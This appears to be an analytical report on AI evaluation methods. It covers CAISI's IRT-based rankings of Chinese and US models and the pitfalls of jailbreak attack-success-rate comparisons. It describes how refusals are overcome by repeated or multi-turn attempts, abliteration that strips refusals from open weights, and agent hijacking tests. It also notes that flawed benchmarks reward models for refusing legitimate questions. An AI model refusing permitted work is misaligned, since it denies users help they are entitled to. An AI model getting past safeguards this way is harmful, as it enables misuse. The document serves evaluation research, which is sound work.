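
If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. LMArena uses the same formula, with an opposing model in place of the task. CAISI starts from a table of each model's results on each task, then finds the abilities and difficulties that fit the table best. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty. Statisticians call the formula the one-parameter model because it assumes tasks differ only in difficulty.

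CAISI then rescales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. A 200-point lead therefore multiplies the odds by about three. The table shows what the May scores imply for two imaginary tasks.

| Model | Score | Chance on an 800-point task | Chance on a 1,200-point task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1260 | 93% | 59% |
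| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 999 | 76% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 50% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 749 | 43% | 7% |

CAISI labels these scores "Elo" because chess ratings use the same 400-point scale. CAISI's scores are not comparable with the Elo ratings in the Artificial Analysis index, which come from contests between models.

IRT can compare models that haven't all taken the same tests. CAISI's table has no score for GPT-5.4 mini on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but the model still gets a combined score from its other results. CAISI also ran DeepSeek on only some of the 285 hacking challenges in the CTF-Archive-Diamond benchmark and used IRT to estimate its score on the full set. If the challenges CAISI used were harder than average, IRT corrects for that.

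The correction works only if the same challenges are hard for DeepSeek as for other models, and the whole method assumes that a single ability explains performance on every task. Real models are less uniform than that. In CAISI's December results, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1 to GPT-5's 91.8 on one mathematics test but only 40.0 to GPT-5's 73.5 on Cybench, a hacking test, and no single ability score could describe both results well.

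Item response theory was designed for testing people and may not suit this kind of data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing. An exam board would normally have far more students than questions, but CAISI fitted its May model to 35 AI models, and one of its software tests alone has 489 tasks.

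### How CAISI and Epoch AI weight the tests

In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area. If only the nine benchmarks in its results table count, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each have 20% of the weight because each is the only benchmark in its area. The three mathematics benchmarks have 6.7% each. One of them has 30 problems, so each problem counts about 11 times as much as one of the 489 software repair tasks.

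These weights matter just as they do in an ordinary average. The usual fitting method for the one-parameter model sets each AI model's ability so that its expected weighted score equals its actual weighted score. If two AI models have taken the same tests, the one with the higher weighted average therefore gets the higher ability. IRT changes the size of the gap between them but not their order, so anyone can check CAISI's order with plain averages.

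The research organisation Epoch AI also uses IRT for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, which the one-parameter model lacks, describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and about 35 more on one with a slope of 0.08.

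Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's slope and noise from the data and sets no weights by subject. A benchmark's influence on a model's score therefore depends on how closely its results follow the general pattern, whereas CAISI chooses in advance to weight hacking and mathematics equally. Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports 90% intervals, while CAISI reports 95% intervals, which would be wider for the same data.

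### Where DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked

The table gives CAISI's combined scores, along with the mean of the test scores in each area.

| Area | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 32 |
| Software engineering | 79.5 | 69.5 | 59 | 57 |
| Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| Natural sciences | 87.5 | 81.5 | 82 | 80.5 |
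| Mathematics | 98.3 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 91.7 |
| Combined IRT score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

The 95% intervals for DeepSeek (772 to 828) and GPT-5.4 mini (703 to 795) overlap. This is a reason for caution about DeepSeek's lead, but two intervals can overlap a little even when one model is clearly ahead. For example, the intervals for scores of 800 ± 28 and 850 ± 28 overlap, although the difference between the scores is 50 ± 40. It is better to calculate the margin on the difference itself, which is √(28² + 46²), or about 54 points, if the errors in the two scores are independent. DeepSeek's lead is then 51 ± 54 points, so DeepSeek could be anywhere from 3 points behind GPT-5.4 mini to 105 ahead.

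DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini therefore belong in one tier. DeepSeek may well be slightly better, since it equals or beats GPT-5.4 mini on all eight tests that both took, but the advantage is too small to confirm from these results. Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek by 199 ± 39 points, so it belongs in a higher tier.

For a buyer choosing within the lower tier, price may matter more than a 51-point difference. CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

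A buyer might also use different weights from CAISI's. With equal weights, Opus 4.6 averages 70.7 over the five areas and DeepSeek averages 63.1. DeepSeek leads only in natural sciences, by 0.5 points, and in mathematics, by 2.7. Opus leads by an average of 13.8 points in the other three areas. Suppose science and mathematics have equal weights and the other three areas share the rest equally. DeepSeek passes Opus only when science and mathematics together have about 90% of the weight:

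0.9 × 1.6 ≈ 0.1 × 13.8

Here 1.6 is DeepSeek's average lead in science and mathematics. Few buyers would choose such weights. The science lead is also smaller than the margins of 2 to 3 points that CAISI later published for DeepSeek on those tests. Changing the weights could put either Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra first on the Artificial Analysis index, but hardly any reasonable weights would put DeepSeek V4 Pro above Opus 4.6 in CAISI's results.

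### How a developer's choice of tests can close the gap

A different set of tests would change the comparison much more easily. DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 are close on six of CAISI's nine tests. They are further apart on CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, which has models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

| Tests | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six close tests | 87.2 | 87.8 |
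| Mean of the other three | 56.3 | 40.7 |

Someone who published only the six close tests could correctly report that DeepSeek was level with Opus or slightly ahead. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), includes two of those six, GPQA and SWE-Bench Verified, and none of the three that weren't close. Most of its remaining tests cover factual knowledge, mathematics, programming, web search and long documents. CAISI found that V4 Pro appears about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, on the tests DeepSeek selected, but performs more like GPT-5, then eight months old, on the tests CAISI selected.

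This does not prove that DeepSeek hid bad results. It could not have run PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and developers normally report well-known benchmarks so that readers can compare models. Developers have also had the most opportunity to tune their models for those benchmarks. DeepSeek's written claims were more modest than its charts. It described V4 Pro as slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning and as trailing the leading models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In DeepSeek's internal agent tests, V4 Pro approached the performance of Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6.

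The test set-ups also differed. DeepSeek ran software tasks with its own agent program, allowing up to 500 steps and a context (the text a model can take into account at once) of up to 512,000 tokens. CAISI used a standard program and a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-Bench Verified. DeepSeek used a special prompt asking for a rigorous proof in V4 Pro's mathematics tests. DeepSeek also left some results for rival models blank because their online services were too busy. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the difference between the two comparisons.

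Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured it at 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results for hacking, agent security or safeguards, so buyers had no developer figures to compare with CAISI's on those subjects.

### The dispute over CAISI's tests

CAISI also chose its tests, and the same three have attracted criticism. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that these tests account for the large gap in combined scores and that each has a problem:

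- CAISI estimated DeepSeek's CTF-Archive-Diamond score from a subset of the challenges.
- Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench.
- CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

CAISI had already addressed the charge of selective testing in its evaluation, saying that it fixed its overall suite in advance and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". It also described PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that it used as uncontaminated, meaning that the questions should not have leaked into the models' training data. Critics object to the secrecy of these tests, but that secrecy is also the main reason for using them, because it helps keep the questions out of training data.

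Removing the disputed tests one at a time shows how much depends on each. The remaining areas have equal weights in every row.

| Tests included | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 70.7 | 63.1 | 7.7 |
| Without PortBench | 72.6 | 66.1 | 6.6 |
| Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 4.0 |
| Without all three | 84.7 | 84.1 | 0.6 |

Brand and Lambert are right that the gap almost disappears without the three tests. The complaint about secrecy applies to less of the gap, because Opus still leads by 4 points without the two non-public tests. Most of that remaining lead comes from hacking, where CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's score.

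UK AISI ran different tests from CAISI's and also found DeepSeek behind Opus 4.6, which suggests that the hacking gap is real. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on 70 short hacking tasks, while GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6. On a longer simulated attack, V4 Pro did worse than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5.

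Fixing the suite in advance prevents an evaluator from dropping tests that give unwelcome results. But the suite may still not represent what buyers need, and it can change from one evaluation to the next. Only four of the nine tests in the May table had been in the December one. CAISI's July table no longer included ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning, and it added a second hacking test, ExploitBench. Without abstract reasoning, Opus's lead in May would have been 5.3 points instead of 7.7.

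Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI and Epoch AI rely on simple agent programs. Models might do better with tools such as Claude Code, which their developers train them to use. That probably applies to both US and Chinese models, though it is unclear which would gain more. Brand believes that open models are close to closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks that closed models are further ahead. UK AISI acknowledges that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune the tests to them.

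The choice to give models equal token budgets also affects the result. UK AISI estimates that one run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but CAISI's ranking doesn't account for this difference in price.

### How many months behind?

CAISI measures the gap between Chinese and US models in months by finding the US model whose scores a Chinese model matches and counting the months between their release dates. Estimates of the gap vary by several months, both for DeepSeek V4 Pro and for open models generally around the time of its release.

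| Estimate by | Based on | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning tests it chose | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | Nine tests in five areas | About 8 months |
| Brand and Lambert | Epoch Capabilities Index, open and closed models | 3 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats DeepSeek's figure as broadly consistent with outside estimates of about seven months. The estimates conflict little, given how much the tests differ.

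Months can also make a small change in capability look large. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months. Chinese models therefore appear to have gained two months on US ones since CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Yet on the eight tests that both took in CAISI's July table, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek are nearly level outside hacking:

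| Area | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond only) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| Software engineering | 58.5 | 58.7 |
| Science and knowledge | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| Mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |

The change of tests between May and July could account for part of the apparent gain. The rest depends largely on hacking. Comparison models are also released at irregular intervals, so a slightly higher score can change a model's closest match to one released several months later.

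UK AISI found that open models trailed closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This gap is the time open models took to reach a level that closed models had already reached, so it doesn't yet reflect the large improvements UK AISI saw in April in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which no open model had matched. A gap measured in points would show those improvements immediately. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match them as quickly.

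By late November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* was reporting estimates that Chinese models trailed US models by up to nine months. It also cited an Epoch AI analysis that put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

### Kimi K3 and the two ExploitBench scores

The third comparison, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. Because of how Moonshot AI's model was hosted, the institutes could run only a few tests, and K3's combined hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone. In each of that benchmark's 41 tasks, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The institutes gave K3's score a wider interval than other models' scores because it is based on so little evidence. The interval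 cannot show whether K3 would do better or worse at other kinds of hacking.

K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 also did better on a simulated attack on a company network, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result on ExploitBench, while the leading US models achieved it in an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

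GLM-5.2's 24% is higher than the 21.4 ± 0.9 in CAISI's earlier report on the same benchmark. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the later score as 24.4, a difference of 3 points. If ± 0.9 is a standard error and the later score is equally precise, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. A change in the test is a more likely explanation than chance.

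The institutes do not explain the difference, and the published settings only suggest possible causes. For the earlier report, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, limited each task to 300 messages and turned on an option called AutoNudge. Anthropic has run the benchmark on its own models in two variants, baseline and nudged, with three trials of each. In the nudged variant, the test software warns a model when it is close to the limit and encourages it to continue if it stops too early. A different variant, number of trials or way of combining them could each move a score by 3 points, but the joint assessment does not state which settings were used.

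If other models' scores had risen by a similar amount, the likely cause would be a change in the test software or scoring. The joint assessment gives only an average for the leading US models, which The Decoder reports as 76.2. The highest score in the earlier report was 57.2, for Mythos Preview. Newer models, different settings or both could explain the increase, so it does not show whether the test software or scoring changed.

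K3 beats GLM-5.2 whichever score is right. Combining the two reports would put K3 (32.2) below Claude Opus 4.8 (38.1), but the unexplained shift of 3 points is about half of that gap. Until the institutes publish the settings, it is safer to compare ExploitBench scores only within the same report.

### GLM-5.2's safeguards

GLM-5.2's position in a ranking based on CAISI's safeguard results would depend on which test was used. Even with the most effective public jailbreak, the model refused most of the malicious hacking requests, all of which stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose. The ten agent tasks that it never refused came from ExploitBench and stated no such purpose. CAISI scored the agent tasks by counting how many messages a model completed before it or its safeguards stopped the work, up to 300.

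This is probably because GLM-5.2's safeguards respond more to openly malicious wording than to the work itself. A model that always refused to develop exploits would be less useful to security researchers, who build them to show that a flaw is serious. For someone worried about misuse, though, the agent test is probably more relevant, because an attacker doesn't need to state a malicious purpose.

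In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the US models, and in more detail, both with and without a jailbreak. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. CAISI measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would count against a model as much as an equally detailed correct one. AI models graded the answers, so grading errors could also affect the results.

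Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed in both subjects. A ranking that counted only compliance would miss this effect.

### Safeguards off for capability, on for resistance

CAISI had the US models' system-level safeguards switched off for the capability tests only. If a filter stops a model halfway through a hacking task, the result shows how well the filter works but not what the model could have done.

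CAISI needed only one configuration for each open-weight model. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters in every test, since that is what someone who downloads the model would have. GLM-5.2's capability and resistance scores therefore come from the same system, whereas CAISI tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in one configuration for capability and another for resistance. CAISI cautions that Z.ai's own online service, which it did not test, might give different results, especially on safeguards.

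All the models ran with their model-level safeguards in place, so refusals could have lowered their capability scores. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks, which suggests that refusals had little effect there. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's short hacking tasks, but UK AISI got past these refusals by trying the same task a few more times.

### What resistance means when anyone can download the model

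People who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, for example through abliteration, which alters the model to remove its tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

UK AISI explains that developers also lose other protections when they release a model's weights, because filters, monitoring and bans on abusive users all require control over access to the model. Training a model to refuse does not require that control, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. The developer also cannot fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

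An open-weight model's resistance score still has some value because it shows how the downloaded model behaves for people who don't modify it, including curious users and those without the skills to do so. The score is most informative when whoever runs the model wants its safeguards to work. In agent hijacking, for example, the attacker is an outsider, and the company running the agent has good reason to keep its defences in place.

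None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. A company choosing an open model to handle its email could reasonably rank the candidates by this result, even if it ignored their scores for refusing malicious requests.

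An open-weight developer has the most control before it releases the weights. In August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave only selected security partners access to the model.

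## When attack success rates can be compared

CAISI gave every model the same malicious requests and chose from the same 30 public jailbreaks. Tests in different jailbreaking papers are rarely matched this closely, because each research team picks its own requests, attempt limit and judge. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft re-examined comparisons in several well-cited papers, and they argue that attack success rates often do not show which system is safer or which jailbreak is stronger.

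They say a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence means the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and measurement validity means each rate measures its quantity accurately. They use a medical trial as an analogy. Comparing three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one isn't coherent, however many patients take part. If researchers use three years for both groups but record some deaths wrongly, the comparison is coherent but the measurement may not be valid.

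To check either condition, evaluators have to state what their rate estimates. They need to define what counts as a success, which population of harmful requests matters, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. The requests in a test are a sample from that population, and the judge is a proxy for the definition of success.

### The best of 392 responses against a single response

An attack success rate is a share of requests, not of individual attacks, so evaluators often make several attempts at each request and record a success if any attempt works. Extra attempts can then raise the rate but never lower it.

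In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their new jailbreak method with an established one on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. They reported success rates of 0.89 for the new method and 0.31 for the old one. With the new method, they collected 392 responses to each request (eight from each of 49 configurations of the model), and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. With the old method, they collected one response per request.

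Suppose a method has a 1% chance of success on each try. Its chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, so it could easily beat 0.31. The new method may still be better than the old one, but we can't tell from these two rates. A coherent comparison would give both methods the same number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the improvement came from repetition. Using Huang's 100 requests and two sizes of Llama 2, they collected 49 responses per request from each of the 49 configurations. The success rate on a single try stayed near 0.2 in almost all of them, but the rate for the best of 49 tries varied widely. In the configurations with higher best-of-49 rates, the attack had a small chance of succeeding on more of the requests, so more requests were likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries, even though the model was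 no more vulnerable on average.

A second rerun used 160 requests from a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, who had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chu's team tried each jailbreak about 50 times per request but sent the plain requests, without a jailbreak, only once. On Llama 2 7B, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each, in a configuration that produces varied responses, the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, and many of the others had scored below 60%.

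The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 cannot establish that the best jailbreak works better than repeating a plain request. The rerun shows that a jailbreak's success rate is little evidence of the jailbreak's own effect unless it exceeds the rate for repeated plain requests.

### How the attempt budget can reverse a ranking

The same problem affects rankings of models. In another invented example, model E complies with each request 2% of the time. Model F complies every time with 10% of the requests and never with the rest.

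| Tries per request | Model E | Model F | Lower success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | E |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10% | E |
| 6 | 11.4% | 10% | F |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | F |

With one try, E looks five times as safe as F. From six tries onwards, F looks safer, and at 100 tries attacks on E succeed for almost nine requests in ten. The single-try rate is the average chance of success across the requests. The rate after many tries also depends on how that chance is spread across them, and with E, every request has some chance of success.

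Which model is safer depends on the attacker. F is safer against someone who can automate thousands of attempts, while E is safer if the developer can limit attempts, for instance by closing accounts after repeated harmful requests, or if most misuse comes from people who try once and give up. F's weakness may also be easier to fix, because a developer can find the requests it fails on by trying each one once. If E and F were open-weight models that people ran on their own computers, nobody could limit the attempts, so the success rates after many attempts would be more relevant.

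*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real results, though between two jailbreak methods rather than two models. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one method had the lower success rate on a single try but the higher rate after 15 tries.

Measuring success over 1,000 tries is expensive, so the researchers developed a way to predict it from a smaller test. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. For large numbers of tries, this leads to a simple rule:

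share of requests still resisted after N tries ≈ share resisted after n tries × (n ÷ N)^k

Fitting the curve to the small test gives the exponent k. The larger k is, the faster resistance falls with more tries. If a model still resists 40% of requests after 100 tries and k is 0.4, it should resist about 16% after 1,000 tries, so its attack success rate would rise from 60% to about 84%. For model F, k is 0 because more tries make no difference.

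Feng and colleagues tested the rule on 159 harmful requests, with three jailbreak methods, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's success rate in those 100 tries as its true rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. If a request has no successes in 100 tries, this method predicts that it will never succeed, although another 900 tries may well produce a success.

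The choice of jailbreak method also changed how the models compared. After 1,000 tries with a method trained on an earlier Llama model, one judge counted successes on 100% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 75% for GPT-4.1 mini. With another method, the rates were 98.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and almost 100% for GPT-4.1 mini. The first result might reflect which model the attack was built for more than which model has better safeguards.

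The predictions and the rates they are tested against both depend on the judges' verdicts. Predictions that accurately forecast how often a judge will report success may therefore not accurately forecast how often a model will give harmful help.

### How judge error changes the rate

The effect of a judge's mistakes on a single-try success rate follows from a short formula:

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

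E(ASR) is the attack success rate that the evaluator should expect to measure. α is the true rate, the share of responses that meet the definition of success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successes that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that the judge labels as successes.

The formula explains why the two systems in the earlier example scored 0.46 and 0.60 although both had a true rate of 50%. The second system's TPR of 0.9 and FPR of 0.3 give an expected rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. The first system's rate of 0.46 corresponds to a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16. The judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and counts more failed attacks on the second as successes, although its overall accuracy is the same for both.

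False alarms matter most for models with strong safeguards. If the second system's true rate were 2% instead of 50%, the expected measured rate would be 31%, almost all of it from harmless responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through the same error rates for a judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above.

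Judges also disagree about the order of real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored two Claude models with two judges:

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Haiku looks safer under the first judge and much less safe under the second. At most one of these rankings is right, and we can't tell which from the success rates alone. Smaller gaps can disappear when the judge changes. In one of the tests by Feng and colleagues, the attack success rate against Llama was 5 points higher than against GPT-4.1 mini under one judge and the same under the other.

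### False alarms over many tries

False alarms inflate the attack success rate more when each request gets more attempts. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If these errors are independent, the judge will flag at least one of 392 responses to a request 98% of the time, so the evaluator would report that the model failed on almost every request.

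*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how often this kind of error occurs in practice. The researchers ran five jailbreak methods against four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. An AI judge first selected the responses it considered harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people agreed that the response was harmful in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, but the percentages for harmful and harmless responses seem to be the wrong way round.)

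The researchers then gave four other judges an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses from this set. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the responses. One judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests, but 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

The judges would score better in an ordinary test than these figures suggest. The set contains only responses that an earlier judge had flagged, so it leaves out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. The human labels also measure willingness to comply, not whether the information would work. The results are still relevant to rankings, because the cases where judges struggle decide a model's success rate.

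The researchers corrected for false alarms by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. The jailbreak method with the highest reported rate on one small model had the lowest rate after this correction. That method tried each request up to 10,000 times, so there were many chances for a false alarm.

This correction can go too far, because a real attacker would keep trying after a false alarm. If each flagged response independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten is harmful. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before concluding that an attack has worked.

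Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed and were usually wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges were most reliable raised their average accuracy to 70%, but it also changed what the test measured. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, an evaluator who drops the hard cases learns less about whether models produce propaganda.

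### Correcting for the judge's errors

If evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems that scored 0.46 and 0.60, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.6 and (0.60 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6. Both equal 0.5, so the false difference disappears. Using the average TPR and FPR for both systems would have widened the gap, giving about 0.38 for the first and 0.62 for the second. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates TPR and FPR by having the judge score a small set of reliably labeled responses, then comparing its verdicts with the labels.

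The same paper corrects a pass mark instead of each score, which suits a buyer who wants a minimum standard rather than a ranking. If the buyer will accept a true success rate of up to 10%, the first system should pass with a measured rate of up to 22% and the second with up to 36%, so a single pass mark for the measured rate would hold the two systems to different standards.

A better judge would need less correction, but judge errors are difficult to remove entirely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites studies in which judges remained inaccurate even after researchers improved their prompts or trained them to match human labels. The correction also becomes unstable as a judge's performance approaches chance, because the TPR and FPR are then almost equal and the formula divides by a number close to zero. Small errors in either rate then produce large errors in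 the result.

### Requests that break no policy

Even a perfect judge does not make attack success rates comparable if the requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, yet even without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of them succeeded, depending on the model. In some categories the rate was above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many did not ask for anything the policies prohibit. For example, one asked how adult content creators manage their online presence.

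They checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy in one case, been borderline in seven and been clearly acceptable in two. Several requests asked only whether the model could do something, and a model that answers "yes" has not yet done anything the policy forbids.

Harmless requests raise some models' success rates more than others'. If 20 out of 100 requests are harmless, a model that answers those 20 and refuses the other 80 gets a success rate of 20%. A model that refuses all 100 gets 0% and ranks higher, although it is less useful and no safer. A ranking based on these requests would encourage developers to make their models refuse more legitimate questions.

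The rerun that reached 0.83 used the same 160 requests. It is good evidence that repetition raises success rates, but it does not mean that Llama 2 will give dangerous help with 83% of harmful requests.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare across topics. Attacks on a model might succeed more often for adult content than for hate speech simply because the adult-content requests are milder. The comparison would be meaningful if the requests on each topic were a fair sample of what people ask, because the rates would then describe how often the model fails in real use.

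### Single requests and longer conversations

An attacker can continue the conversation after a refusal and adapt each message to the model's earlier responses. Multi-turn tests allow this, while single-turn tests end after the model responds to one message. AILuminate, a large safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, uses only single-turn prompts.

*SAGE* (2025) tested seven models both ways, with the same starting requests. Its "defect rate" covers unsafe behaviour in general rather than successful jailbreaks.

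| Model | Single-turn defect rate | Multi-turn defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.02% | 8.16% |
| GPT-4o | 3.69% | 5.70% |

Mixtral did better than GPT-4o on single messages and worse in conversations. Some models also changed rank in *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), a newer study of different models that scored how safely they respond to requests involving Chinese teenagers. The single-turn and multi-turn rankings were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

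Jailbreak results for more recent commercial models come from Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in showing that models need protection. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found that the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% in single-turn tests to 24.68% in multi-turn tests. The rate against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from about 34% to 7.89%, the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models.

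The reversal is too large to be due to chance. Cisco made about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, spread over about 97 conversations. Even if each conversation counts as one observation, the 17-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite is more than three standard errors. Judge error is harder to rule out, because Conley and Chang used existing success labels without rechecking them and did not report error rates for each model.

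Cisco used different kinds of attack in its single-turn and multi-turn tests, so the fall in Nova 2 Lite's attack success rate from 34% in the single-turn test to 7.89% in the multi-turn test may reflect the attacks instead of the number of turns. It doesn't show that longer conversations make the model safer. Comparing two models within either test is more reliable than comparing results across the two. A buyer choosing a chatbot would probably care more about the multi-turn ranking, while a company that uses a model to process one document at a time might care more about the single-turn ranking.

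### What better comparisons would cost

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations to evaluators:

- Define exactly what the success rate is meant to measure.
- Make sure that the quantities being compared are comparable and support the intended claim.
- Check that complying with each request would really count as harmful.
- Report the judge's performance separately for each model and jailbreak method, and correct for differences where they matter.

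The first two require little beyond careful planning. Evaluators also need to save the result of every attempt, which adds almost nothing to the cost of a test. Readers cannot calculate a single-try rate from a published best-of-50 rate, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments.

Checking the requests is also practical. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on each of 160 requests, the work takes about 53 hours of reviewer time, and the evaluator can then use the same requests for every model.

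Measuring the judge's errors takes more work. If people label 100 real successes and 100 failures for each combination of model and jailbreak method, ten models and five methods would require 10,000 labels, or about 330 hours at two minutes per label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 labels. A government institute or a large AI company could label 10,000 responses, but many university groups could not. Comparing the ten models on a single jailbreak method would require only 2,000 labels, or about 67 hours.

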